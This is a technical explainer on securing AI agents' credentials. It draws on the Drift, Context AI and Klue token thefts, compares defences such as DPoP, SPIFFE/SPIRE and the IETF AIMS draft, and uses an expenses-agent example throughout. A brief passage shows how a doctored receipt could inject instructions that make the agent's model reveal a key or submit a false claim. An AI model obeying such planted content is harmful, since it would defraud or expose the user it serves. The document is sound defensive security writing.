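Salesloft's instructions for reconnecting Drift after the attack tell an administrator to open Drift's settings, click to connect an account, log in with Salesforce credentials and authorise the connection. If the company requires MFA with a passkey, the administrator completes this step during that login. Salesforce then issues tokens to Drift, which keeps them on its own servers and uses them from then on without the administrator.

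The attackers presented those bearer tokens, which Salesforce accepted without requiring another sign-in. According to SpecterOps, customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without realising it, because Drift looked to them like another approved app.

Ana's expenses agent is less exposed to this kind of theft because her employer runs it and keeps its tokens in the employer's own cloud. If she subscribed to a vendor's expenses agent, the vendor would hold the tokens for her mail and claims alongside those of every other customer. An attacker who broke into the vendor's systems could use all of them, however well Ana protected her own sign-in.

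### Testing the controls against the facts

An attacker who copies a token and uses it elsewhere is easier for security controls to stop than one who runs code on the operator's own machines.

| Control | Attacker uses a copied token from another machine | Attacker runs code on the operator's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in by the customer | No effect | No effect |
| Shorter token life | Limits how long each copy works | Little effect, because the attacker can collect new tokens |
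| Narrower permissions | Less to steal | Less to steal |
| Network restrictions | Blocks requests from outside the allowed addresses | No effect, because requests come from an allowed address |
| Sender-constrained tokens | Blocks the request unless the attacker also has the key | No effect while the attacker can use the key |
| Faster revocation | Ends access once someone notices | Ends access, but new tokens are at risk until the attacker is out |

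Network restrictions are the defence with the best evidence. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that attackers tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because their address wasn't on Okta's list of permitted addresses. Zscaler had no such list and lost data to the same attackers. All of Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of addresses, so every customer could in principle have done what Okta did. Larsen and colleagues list 20 malicious addresses, 18 of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. But the attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's account from an AWS address, and Drift also ran on AWS, so the list needs to permit only Drift's own addresses, not all of Amazon's.

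Few companies had set this up. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that it can take days or weeks of testing, and many online services don't offer the option. He also thinks the attackers ran one script against everybody and didn't keep trying, so Okta's success doesn't show what would have happened if they had tried again from inside Drift's network.

Shorter token lifetimes would probably have helped less than one might expect. The Cloudflare export took three minutes and 22 seconds, well within the life of a one-hour token. The attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, and if they also took Drift's client secret, they could have exchanged the refresh tokens for new access tokens whenever the old ones expired. Expiry would matter more if the attackers copied the tokens in June and waited until August to use them. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services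 every week, which would make older stolen copies useless but would not stop a theft that takes minutes.

Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but left its token active and planned to retire it by the end of August. If it had revoked the token when it stopped using Drift, the attackers could not have used the token against it.

Narrower permissions could have spared many customers the worst of the damage, though they wouldn't have kept the attackers out. A website chatbot may need to look up a contact or create a new case, but it probably doesn't need to export every support case a company has ever handled, and the passwords were in those cases. Access was more limited in Google Workspace, where the stolen email tokens opened only the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

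Salesloft revoked the stolen tokens too late to protect anyone's Salesforce data. It detected the problem and revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began and two days after the last confirmed one. Zscaler revoked its own token as soon as Salesforce alerted it, but its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that by then it "didn't really matter". Okta promotes a standard that would let services warn each other and revoke tokens everywhere at once. That would have shortened the three days between the revocation and Cloudflare's notification, but only after somebody had noticed the theft. An alert on the unfamiliar login of 12 August would have given Cloudflare more than four days to act before the export.

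Revoking tokens also left some connections open. Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally by changing Drift's client keys, but customers who had connected other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves with the provider. Each password or key that the attackers found in a support case also had to be replaced separately.

### A copied token and a captured machine

Bradbury argues that sender-constrained tokens, made with the DPoP method, would have avoided the central problem. The attackers used Drift's tokens from rented servers and through Tor. If Salesforce had required proof that the sender held the matching private key, a copied token alone would not have worked.

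The outcome would then have depended on where Drift kept the private key. If the key had been in an ordinary file or environment variable near the tokens, attackers who could read the tokens could probably have stolen the key too. Storing the key in hardware or a separate key service can prevent attackers from copying it.

Even then, someone who controls the machine can request signatures just as Drift's own software does. Salesforce would receive valid tokens and proofs from Drift's usual address, so Okta's list of permitted addresses wouldn't help either. But the attackers would have to stay inside Salesloft's systems for as long as they wanted data, and send their queries through servers that Salesloft could monitor. They would lose access when Salesloft removed them. The Drift attackers had already reached the AWS environment, but there is no public information on whether they could have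 run their own code there, so Bradbury's claim is plausible but unproven.

### Leaked AI keys and the thefts of 2026

Thieves want keys for AI services because they can use them to run expensive models on someone else's bill, and many of these keys are bearer credentials with no built-in expiry. In October 2026, OpenCode, a coding agent, disclosed a breach of its Console service. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), the company estimated that the breach may have exposed the AI-provider keys of 1.4% of its users, and it told them to revoke those keys. Revoking a key stops every agent that shares it.

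A theft more like Drift's came to light in April 2026. Context AI had offered a workspace whose agents made documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) says that the company stopped an intruder in its AWS environment in March and shut the environment down. It learned only a month later, with information from the web-hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which shutting down the servers would not have cancelled.

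Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the agent "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems, and read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

The theft involving Context AI and Vercel confirms what the Drift theft showed about sign-in and bearer tokens, but it makes permissions look more important. An agent that works across someone's applications needs wider access than a website chatbot, and a single Vercel employee could grant that access without the company assessing the vendor. Context AI says that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. Context AI has an interest in sharing the blame, but any employer can limit the permissions that staff may grant and vet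 the apps they connect.

In June 2026 attackers stole tokens from Klue, an AI platform for researching competitors. Martin, on the trade site Salesforce Ben, compares the case to Drift. The attackers entered on 11 June with an old testing credential and installed a code update that collected OAuth tokens, according to Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data*. Klue identified the activity the next day (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*), and Salesforce disabled the connection on 17 June.

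Klue's attackers ran their own code inside Klue's systems. Sender-constraining the stolen tokens would have made them useless elsewhere, but the attackers' code might have been able to use Klue's key to fetch the same records from inside. Narrow permissions would still have limited the loss, and so would removing old credentials. Attackers got into both Klue's systems and Zscaler's Salesforce account through credentials that the companies no longer used.

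## SPIFFE certificates for running agents

The Drift attackers used keys that Salesloft kept in GitHub to get from its source code to its cloud servers. Many operators store keys this way because a program needs a credential before it can connect to anything. Moving the key to a secret store doesn't solve the problem, because the program then needs another credential to open the store.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that avoids this first stored secret. SPIRE is the main software that implements it. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, describes its purpose as giving short-lived programs credentials without using secrets. The operating system and the cloud provider supply facts about the program and the machine it runs on, and SPIRE issues a certificate if those facts match a record the operator made earlier.

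SPIRE runs a background program on each machine. Its documentation calls this program an "agent", but the program contains no AI model. The text below calls it the local SPIRE process and uses "agent" only for AI agents.

### How the expenses agent gets its certificate

Suppose Ana's employer runs the expenses agent in a container on an AWS server. An administrator first registers it with the employer's SPIRE server under a SPIFFE ID, such as:

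`spiffe://employer.example/agents/expenses`

The part before the path, employer.example, is the trust domain. According to *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025), it marks the administrative and cryptographic boundary within which SPIFFE identities are issued. The employer chooses the path. The registration also lists selectors, properties a program must have to receive this name. They might include the hash of its container image (the packaged files it starts from) and its account in Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines.

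SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next:

1. The local SPIRE process starts and obtains a document from AWS that identifies the machine.
2. It sends the document to the SPIRE server, which checks it with AWS and gives the local process a certificate of its own.
3. The server sends the registrations that this machine may use. The local process generates a key pair for each one, the server signs the certificates, and the local process keeps them ready.
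4. The expenses agent starts and asks the local process for its identity through a channel inside the machine. It presents no password.
5. The local process finds out from the operating system which program is calling, and looks up its image, account and other properties.
6. If the properties match the registration, the local process hands over the certificate and its private key.
7. The agent uses them to open a mutual TLS connection to the accounting service.

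SPIRE still relies on some trust established outside it. The local process needs the SPIRE server's public keys before it first connects, or an impostor could pose as the server. A machine that no cloud provider can identify may need a join token, a single-use secret that lasts ten minutes by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. Anyone who controls the employer's AWS account may be able to start a machine that passes the checks.

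Security depends on the selectors as much as on the cryptography. If the employer registers only a Kubernetes account, anyone who can run software under that account can get the expenses agent's certificate. Requiring a particular image hash prevents this, but the employer then has to update the registration with every release.

Agents that write and run code create another risk. If the code runs in the agent's own container, it may match the same selectors as the agent and get the same certificate. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends running such code in a separate, temporary sandbox with no credentials.

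### What the accounting service checks

SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* specifies a normal X.509 certificate with a few extra rules. SVID stands for SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document.

| Field | In the agent's certificate | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative name | `spiffe://employer.example/agents/expenses` | It contains exactly one URI, which starts with "spiffe" and has a path after the trust domain |
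| Basic constraints | Not a certificate authority | The authority flag is false |
| Key usage | Digital signatures | The key may not sign certificates or revocation lists |
| Extended key usage | Client and server authentication | The certificate is valid for the agent's end of the connection |
| Validity | 09:00 to 10:00 | The current time falls within this hour |
| Signature | From the employer's SPIRE server | It leads back to a key that the service trusts for employer.example |

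The last check needs care when a service accepts agents from several companies. According to SPIFFE, many software libraries don't support X.509's name restrictions for URIs, so the service should keep each company's trusted keys separate. Otherwise another company's certificate authority could sign a certificate in the name of Ana's employer.

Passing these checks gives the service a reliable name, but the service must still look up what that name may do.

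### Why the employer uses a private authority

By default, the SPIRE server creates its own root certificate. It can also get its signing certificate from a private authority that the employer already uses, such as one offered by AWS or Google. The employer can then choose the certificates' names and lifetimes and issue as many as it needs.

Public certificate authorities, whose certificates browsers accept, are poorly suited to issuing certificates to running agents. Public web certificates identify domain names and IP addresses, and a public authority can't inspect a container in the employer's cloud.

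The rules for public certificates are also moving away from this use. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules, adopted a schedule for shortening their lifetimes:

| Date of issue | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

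Even 47 days is 1,128 times SPIRE's default certificate lifetime of one hour. Public certificate authorities are also removing client authentication from web certificates in response to Google's rules for the authorities that Chrome trusts. Let's Encrypt, a large free authority, scheduled 11 February 2026 for removing it from default certificates, and other authorities have set their own dates. Operators that use public certificates to identify their agents will need to replace those certificates.

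The accounting service can keep a public certificate for itself, since the agent can check it just as a browser would. To check the agent's certificate, the service needs the public keys of the employer's private authority, which SPIRE can publish at a web address. Once two companies have agreed to trust each other, SPIRE can also fetch the other organisation's keys regularly to keep them up to date.

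### Renewal, theft and revocation

SPIRE certificates last an hour by default, and the local process renews them halfway through, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* explains. If an employer has 1,000 agents, each with its own certificate, the SPIRE server must sign

1,000 ÷ 1,800 seconds ≈ 0.56 certificates a second.

The server's default limit is 500 signing requests a second from each IP address, so this load is very light. Even two-minute certificates, renewed every minute, would need only about 17 signatures a second.

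But very short lifetimes leave less time to repair a fault. With one-hour certificates, the SPIRE server can be down for nearly 30 minutes before any certificate expires, while with two-minute certificates, agents start losing their identities after about a minute. After repeated failures to reach the server, the local process may also wait up to four minutes before trying again, longer than a two-minute certificate lasts. Clocks must also be accurate. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) warns that if a server's clock is a day off, every other machine will reject the certificates it issues.

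An attacker who copies the expenses agent's certificate and private key ten minutes after issue can use them for 50 more minutes. Renewing the certificate after 30 minutes doesn't shorten that time, because the old one stays valid for the full hour. An attacker who remains on the machine can also copy the next certificate and key.

The employer can delete the agent's registration to stop further renewals, but the stolen certificate will work until it expires. The accounting service can stop it sooner by refusing the agent's SPIFFE ID, although this also blocks the real agent. If the employer knows which certificate was stolen, the service can refuse that one by its serial number.

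Theft of the server's signing key is much worse, because the thief can create a certificate for any agent in the trust domain. The employer then has to replace the signing key and every certificate that depends on it. SPIRL's *Signing Key Rotation*, the documentation for a commercial SPIFFE product, describes an emergency procedure in which each local process waits up to 60 seconds before renewing, so that they don't all renew at once. Replacing every X.509 certificate typically takes minutes. The product can't replace signed tokens this way, and they stay valid for up to 24 hours by default.

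### Agents that live for seconds

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a different credential for agents, argues that X.509 certificates take too long to issue for short-lived agents. The paper gives no measured issuance time for SPIRE, and the available evidence mostly weighs against its claim.

*CRISP* (2024), a study of protected storage, includes a load test of SPIRE. The researchers started up to 25 local SPIRE processes, each responsible for 9,000 certificates with lifetimes between 20 and 120 seconds. Even if all 225,000 certificates had lasted 120 seconds and been renewed every 60, SPIRE would have had to sign 3,750 a second, thousands of times the load from 1,000 agents with one-hour certificates. On ordinary servers, signing throughput kept rising as the researchers added processes.

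The test measured how many certificates SPIRE could sign, not how long a new agent waits for one. But an agent that is already registered usually doesn't wait for a signature, because the local process already has the agent's certificate. By default, a machine keeps about 1,000 certificates ready.

Prakash's objection is stronger when every new agent needs its own name. The SPIRE server may take five seconds to detect a new registration, and the local process may take another five to fetch it. An agent that runs for eight seconds could finish its work before its certificate arrives. Operators can shorten these intervals, which increases the load on the server, or register a pool of names in advance.

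New machines can be slower still, because SPIRE's default settings allow each IP address only one attempt per second to prove a machine's identity. At that rate, 1,000 new machines behind one address would need almost 17 minutes. The delay matters if every agent gets its own virtual machine, but hardly at all if many agents share machines that are already running.

*Providing mTLS Identities to Lambdas*, from the payments company Square, describes a production system that gives mutual TLS certificates to AWS Lambda functions, which often run for only seconds. SPIRE can place certificates and private keys in AWS's secret store for software that can't run beside a local SPIRE process. This makes them available quickly but reintroduces a stored secret, which AWS's access rules have to protect.

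### Keys and evidence from hardware

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that can sign with a private key without releasing it. SPIRE can use a TPM instead of a cloud provider's document to identify a machine. With a TPM, an attacker who copies the machine's disk can't use the copy to impersonate the machine elsewhere.

The expenses agent's own private key isn't kept in the chip. The local process gives it to the agent in a form that ordinary software can read, so malware inside the agent may be able to copy it. The local process has built-in support for storing its own keys on disk or in memory, but needs an extra plugin to store them in hardware. The SPIRE server can keep its more valuable signing key in a separate service such as AWS's key manager.

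Some processors can also run software in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the rest of the machine can't normally read. The processor computes a hash of the software and signs a report containing it. Before releasing a key, a verifier can check the report against a list of approved hashes. This would make it much harder for an administrator of the machine to alter the agent or read its key.

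In *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025), measuring a complete Linux kernel for these checks took up to 1.1 seconds. Reusing earlier measurements of the same function cut this to about 0.25 milliseconds when the function started again. A one-second check matters much more for an agent that runs for three seconds than for one that runs all day.

In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes giving each agent instance a SPIFFE certificate and tying its access tokens to the measurement of its protected environment. A compromised program elsewhere on the machine then couldn't reuse the tokens. Sharma says a remote hardware check takes 200 milliseconds or more and would run it once per period, such as every minute, rather than before every action. Sharma has not yet tested the design on production hardware.

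Protecting SPIRE itself also reduces performance. In the CRISP tests, one SPIRE server could no longer keep up with the load after it was moved into a trusted execution environment. With ten servers, performance was still on average 25% below that of a single ordinary server.

### What a certificate can show about an agent

Each part of an agent needs its own evidence:

| Part of the agent | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
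|---|---|---|
| Machine | A cloud provider's document or a TPM signature | Who else can control the machine |
| Program code | The container image's hash or a processor measurement | Bugs, and code that the agent loads or writes later |
| Configuration | A measurement that includes the settings | Changes made after the check |
| Model version | A hash of model files stored with the agent | Which model an outside provider runs behind its API |
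| Fixed instructions | A hash of the prompt file | Instructions that arrive later in mail, receipts or web pages |
| Next action | None | Whether the agent will do what Ana wants |

The model is often the hardest part to verify. If the expenses agent sends its prompts to a model company, a measurement of the agent's container can confirm which model name it requests, but not which weights the company uses to answer. A model on the employer's own machines is easier to check, provided the measurement covers it. The measurement in Sharma's design doesn't cover the model, because the model runs on a graphics processor outside the protected environment.

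A standard SPIFFE certificate doesn't contain the evidence behind the name it carries. The accounting service reads the name and relies on the employer to have assigned it correctly. The employer could include a version in the name, such as `/agents/expenses/v12`, but this is useful only if the registration requires the image for version 12. Otsuka and colleagues make the more general point that workload identity authenticates the container but not its content.

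To get the evidence itself, a service would need remote attestation, where the service or a verifier it trusts examines a report from the agent's machine. Segat describes an experimental SPIRE plugin that issues identities only on machines that pass a TPM-based integrity check. Segat also describes two early internet drafts for sending hardware evidence with a workload's identity. None of this is a standard part of SPIRE.

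### SPIFFE in use

SPIFFE was running at large scale before companies started applying it to AI agents. Uber's *Our Journey Adopting SPIFFE/SPIRE* describes 4,500 services running on hundreds of thousands of machines across four clouds. Square had used mutual TLS for years, with short-lived certificates from its own authority, and has been gradually moving its services to SPIRE. These deployments are good evidence that the method works for conventional software, but weaker evidence that it works for agents, whose behaviour is harder to predict from a program's name.

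Agent projects have begun to build on SPIFFE. Microsoft's *ADR-002* (2026), a project's design decision record, specifies SPIFFE instead of a custom certificate system, with a certificate for every agent that expires after one hour. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) combines SPIFFE certificates with OAuth token exchange, in which software trades one token for another with more suitable permissions. The certificate identifies the agent, and the token identifies the user the agent is working for.

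Block uses a similar combination inside the company. Block's *Who's Asking?* follows an engineer who asks an AI tool to investigate a fault. If the tool acted only under its own identity, it would need enough access to serve everyone who uses it. If it used only the engineer's identity, other systems couldn't apply stricter rules to the tool than to the engineer. Block therefore keeps both visible:

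1. When the engineer's request enters the company's systems, an issuer signs a short-lived token that identifies the engineer.
2. For work that will outlast the request, the tool exchanges this for a token that names both the engineer and the tool. The tool's part rests on its workload identity.
3. The tool presents the new token to another service. An authorization system looks up *G*, the permissions the engineer has now, and *C*, the permissions the engineer has agreed to delegate to this tool.
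4. The system computes the tool's effective permissions, *E* = *G* ∩ *C*, and the service applies its own rules before allowing the action.

Suppose Ana's employer adopted this system. Ana can create claims and approve her team's, but she has delegated only the creation of claims to the expenses agent, so the agent can't approve any. If her employer later removes her right to create claims, the agent loses it too, even though Ana never withdrew her consent. If she has no consent record for the agent, *E* is empty.

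For short requests, the tool forwards the engineer's first token, which doesn't name the tool or limit it to delegated permissions. Only the exchange in step 2 adds those protections. Block doesn't say which system supplies the tool's workload identity, but SPIFFE is a likely candidate because Square uses SPIRE. Block also gives no figures on attacks or errors that the design prevented.

### Identical copies

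If Ana's employer starts four copies of the expenses agent under one Kubernetes account, a common set-up gives all four the same SPIFFE ID. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, an article from the networking company Solo.io, argues that this works for conventional services but not for agents. Its example is a trading agent that starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. while three copies with the same code behave differently. Each has built up its own context, but an investigator can't tell from the shared ID which one made the trades.

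SPIFFE allows a separate name for each copy of an agent, such as `/agents/expenses/instance/003`. But according to the article, administrators can't easily write rules for names that don't exist yet. One answer is to apply permissions to everything under `/agents/expenses/` and record the full name in the logs. Microsoft's design makes this kind of rule possible by including identifiers for both the agent's blueprint and the individual agent. Both identifiers have to fit into one SPIFFE ID, since services must reject certificates with more than one URI.

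Giving each copy of an agent its own name requires more registrations and, for very short-lived agents, adds waiting time. Separate names are worth it when copies keep their own memories or serve different users. If each copy handles one receipt and keeps no memory of it, a task number in the employer's log may be enough.

A unique name also doesn't guarantee a unique agent, since someone could copy instance 003's private key. Otsuka and colleagues argue that operators can't enforce uniqueness without tying the identity to hardware.

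### Dependence on the operator's infrastructure

Prakash also objects that SPIRE needs dedicated servers, registrations and certificate authorities. This is fair for a small operator with two agents, who may find a cloud provider's own identity system easier. An employer that already runs hundreds of services can add agents to an existing SPIRE system with much less setup.

SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* describes lower-level SPIRE servers that hold their own signing certificates and keep working if the top-level server is down. They can run in different clouds, which helps contain a failure in one cloud. But these servers don't help an operator that can't install a SPIRE process where its agent runs, as may happen when a vendor hosts the agent. The vendor would then have to issue the identity, and the accounting service would have to trust the vendor.

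SPIFFE is harder to use when agents contact companies that their operator has never dealt with, because administrators have to set up the relationship between two trust domains before SPIRE can connect them. Segat considers SPIRE a promising basis for unplanned contact between organisations and proposes a shared ledger to distribute and govern the trusted keys. Until something like that exists, SPIFFE fits Ana's regular accounting service much better than a website her agent visits once.

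### Connections that end at a gateway

Mutual TLS identifies the two ends of a connection, but the agent may not connect directly to the accounting service. Podala Narasimha notes that gateways now commonly sit in front of agent tools and end the encrypted connection. The gateway then opens a second connection to the service with its own certificate, so the service can verify the gateway but does not receive the agent's proof of identity.

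Operators often want a gateway between the agent and the service because it can inspect each request and, for example, block a claim above €200 before the accounting service receives it. If both connections use SPIFFE certificates, the gateway can verify the agent, and the service can verify the gateway, which passes on the agent's name. The service has to trust the gateway to report the correct name, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can claim to be any agent behind it.

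Alternatively, the agent can send a signed token inside the request. Palo Alto Networks recommends SPIFFE's token format, the JWT-SVID, when a load balancer terminates the TLS connection. The token passes through the gateway intact, and the service can check its signature. But it is a bearer token, so a compromised gateway can copy it and use it until it expires, which by default in SPIRE is five minutes after issue. To prevent this, the agent must also sign the request with a key the gateway doesn't have.

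## The IETF draft on authenticating agents across services

A signature that passes through a gateway is useful only if the receiving service can check it, so the two companies have to use the same format. Much of the work on such formats happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including TLS and OAuth.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes a way to combine existing standards for agents. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They first posted the draft on 2 March 2026 as an individual submission, which anyone can make and which has no formal standing.

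The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has adopted the draft, and by 9 September the group's document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still not a standard. The details below come from version 03 of 6 July, the last individual version.

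### What follows if an agent is a workload

Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until the model or the agent's own logic ends the task. On this view, Ana's expenses agent needs a name, a credential and some permissions, like any other workload. Standards for all of these exist or are well advanced. *Assembly Required*, published by IDPro, an association of identity professionals, presents the draft's side. It calls the problem an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, and objects that new proposals for agents kept reinventing token formats and even the idea of a workload identity.

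The draft calls the combined model the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. It isn't a product, and an operator can spread its functions over several systems.

| Layer | What it does | What the draft proposes | Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Gives the agent one stable name | A WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://employer.example/agents/expenses` |
| Credentials | Tie the name to a key | Short-lived certificates or signed tokens | A one-hour certificate |
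| Provisioning | Checks the agent, then issues and renews its credentials | SPIFFE or a similar system | SPIRE checks the container image |
| Authentication | Proves that the agent controls the key | Mutual TLS, proof tokens or signed HTTP messages | It signs each request |
| Authorization | Decides what the agent may do | OAuth | It holds a token for creating claims |
| Monitoring | Records actions and responds to new risks | Audit logs and the Shared Signals Framework | The service learns that Ana has left the company |

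In March, Kasselman and colleagues described attestation as a separate layer and compared it to the identity check a person goes through before opening an account. Version 03 makes it part of provisioning and calls it "posture assessment". The evidence can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which name the credential carries and how long it lasts. The draft doesn't require any particular kind of evidence, so one operator might rely on a hardware measurement and another on its own assertion. The accounting service can't tell which was used unless the credential includes that information.

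Version 03 also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. Yaron Sheffer had asked for this rule in a June review on the WIMSE mailing list. In reply, Bu (2026) suggested putting keys and signing behind a separate component that can refuse the model's requests. With this design, the doctored hotel receipt couldn't make the model reveal the agent's private key. It could still make the model submit a false claim for signing, and the component would sign it unless its own rules caught it.

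The monitoring layer covers what happens after the agent gets access. Services can signal each other that, for example, a session has ended or someone may be replaying a token, and the recipient should then reduce or end the agent's access. The draft otherwise relies on short credential lifetimes instead of explicit revocation. Sheffer objected that the draft described issuing and renewing credentials but not retiring them, and wanted the names of retired agents kept for later investigations. Version 03 still lists only initial provisioning and renewal.

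### One request through a gateway

Suppose the expenses agent files Ana's €84 train claim through her employer's gateway. The agent already has a certificate from SPIRE. It also has a Workload Identity Token, a signed statement from the employer that contains the agent's name and public key. Unlike a bearer token, this token can't be used without the matching private key.

1. The agent writes the request and attaches its access token, its identity token and a new proof token signed with its private key.
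2. It sends all this to the gateway over mutual TLS. The gateway checks the agent's certificate and confirms that the claim is below €200.
3. The gateway opens a second mutual TLS connection, using its own certificate, and forwards the request to the accounting service.
4. The service checks the certificate on that connection, which belongs to the gateway.
5. The service verifies the identity token with the employer's public key, and takes the agent's name and public key from it.
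6. With the agent's public key, the service verifies the proof token.
7. The service validates the access token and files the claim.

At step 4 the service can identify only its immediate caller, because the agent's signature from the first handshake isn't valid in the second. Channel binding has this effect even when the employer installed the gateway deliberately.

The proof token carries the agent's identity past the gateway because it is part of the request rather than the connection. WIMSE calls it a Workload Proof Token, and it contains these fields:

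| Field | Content | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The accounting service's address | Use at another service |
| Expiry | A time shortly after signing | Use of an old recording |
| Unique identifier | A value for this proof only | A second use, if the service remembers the first |
| Identity token hash | A hash of the agent's identity token | Pairing the proof with a different identity token |
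| Other hashes (optional) | For example, a hash of a transaction token | Pairing the proof with a different transaction |

None of these fields is a hash of the claim, so a compromised gateway could change €84 to €184 and forward the original proof, which would still verify. It could also hold the request and deliver it just before the proof expires. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs aren't bound to the underlying connection, so the service has to guard against relay and replay by other means.

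The draft's alternative, HTTP Message Signatures, covers more of the request. The agent signs the method, the path, its identity token and a hash of the content, so the service would detect a changed amount. The path doesn't include the host name, so the agent must sign that separately to protect it. But a gateway can't make legitimate changes to the signed parts, such as correcting a currency code, without breaking the signature.

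### Tying an access token to a key

The identity and proof tokens show which agent sent the request, but the access token gives that agent permission to create claims. The access token needs its own sender constraint. Otherwise, someone who steals a copy can use it wherever the service accepts it without a proof token.

DPoP, the method that Fett and colleagues defined, starts when the agent asks for an access token. The agent signs a first proof with its private key, and the authorization server writes a hash of the matching public key into the token. From then on, the agent sends a new proof with every request:

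| Part of the proof | Example |
|---|---|
| Public key | The agent's public key |
| Method | POST |
| Address | `https://api.ledger.example/claims` |
| Time | 09:05:00 on 7 December 2026 |
| Unique number | A random value that the agent uses once |
| Token hash | SHA-256 of the access token |
| Signature | The agent's signature over everything above |

The service verifies the signature, compares the method and address with the request it received, and confirms that the proof is recent. It also makes two comparisons:

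hash(public key in the proof) = key hash in the access token

SHA-256(access token) = token hash in the proof

A thief who has only the token can create a key pair and sign a proof that looks right, but the first comparison will fail because the token contains the hash of a different key. The second comparison stops someone from attaching one of the agent's proofs to another token.

A thief who copies both the token and a proof can't use them at a different address. The thief may be able to resend the request to the same address within a few seconds or minutes, unless the service keeps a list of the proof numbers it has already seen. DPoP doesn't sign the request's content or the part of the address after a question mark. An attacker who controls the agent for a minute could sign proofs dated next week and save them. The service can block these by requiring each proof to include a fresh value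 from the service. No version of DPoP helps while the attacker can still make the agent's machine sign proofs, as Klue's attackers might have done.

The other method uses the agent's certificate. The agent requests its token over mutual TLS, and the authorization server writes the certificate's fingerprint, again a SHA-256 hash, into the token. Whenever the agent uses the token, the service compares that fingerprint with the certificate on the connection. The agent doesn't have to sign each request separately, and a thief without the private key can't open a connection with that certificate.

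This fails behind a gateway because the service receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's, so the fingerprints don't match. The service would have to trust the gateway to report the agent's certificate correctly. Short-lived certificates also cause problems, because the token is tied to the fingerprint of a single certificate. When SPIRE replaces the agent's certificate after 30 minutes, the agent also needs a new access token, even if the old one was valid for another half hour.

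| Method | Thief with a copied token | Honest gateway in between | Gateway changes the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound token | Rejected | Rejected, unless the service trusts the gateway's report | Not detected |
| DPoP | Rejected | Works, if the proof names the service's own address | Not detected |
| Token bound through signed HTTP messages | Rejected | Works, if the gateway leaves the signed parts alone | Detected, if the signature covers the content |

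*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes the method in the last row. DPoP and certificate-bound tokens depend on SHA-256, which some organisations' security rules prohibit. *Additional Hash Algorithms for OAuth 2.0 PKCE and Proof-of-Possession* (Skokan, 2026) would let those organisations use SHA-512 instead.

### Naming both Ana and the agent

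Under the draft, an access token identifies the user in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in `client_id`. If Ana approves the agent in her browser, the accounting service can therefore identify both of them from the token alone. When the agent has to pass her authority on to another system, it can use OAuth token exchange, which has its own way of showing who is acting.

Suppose Ana is signed in to her employer's intranet and asks the agent to check her train claim against the company's travel system. The intranet gives the agent a token that identifies Ana. The agent sends this to the employer's authorization server as the subject token, together with its own credential as the actor token. The server checks both, decides whether this agent may act for Ana, and issues a new token:

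```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.employer.example",
  "sub": "ana@employer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://employer.example/agents/expenses"
  },
  "aud": "https://travel.employer.example",
  "scope": "bookings.read",
  "exp": 1796634900
}
```

The employer's server issued the token, which is good only for reading bookings in the travel system until 09:15 UTC on 7 December 2026. The `act` field, or actor claim, identifies the party using the token, which makes this delegation. The travel system can let Ana change her bookings while limiting the agent to reading them, and the log shows which of them made a request.

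The same exchange can produce a token without an actor, which lets the agent impersonate Ana. If the agent then downloads two years of bookings at 3 a.m., the download appears in the log under Ana's name, and the administrator can't block the agent in that service without blocking her too.

If the agent calls a second agent, the new token can nest the record of the earlier actor inside that of the current one. Under the token exchange standard, services are to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. Listing the actors therefore doesn't limit anyone's rights by itself, though some prototypes make each agent narrow the rights it passes on.

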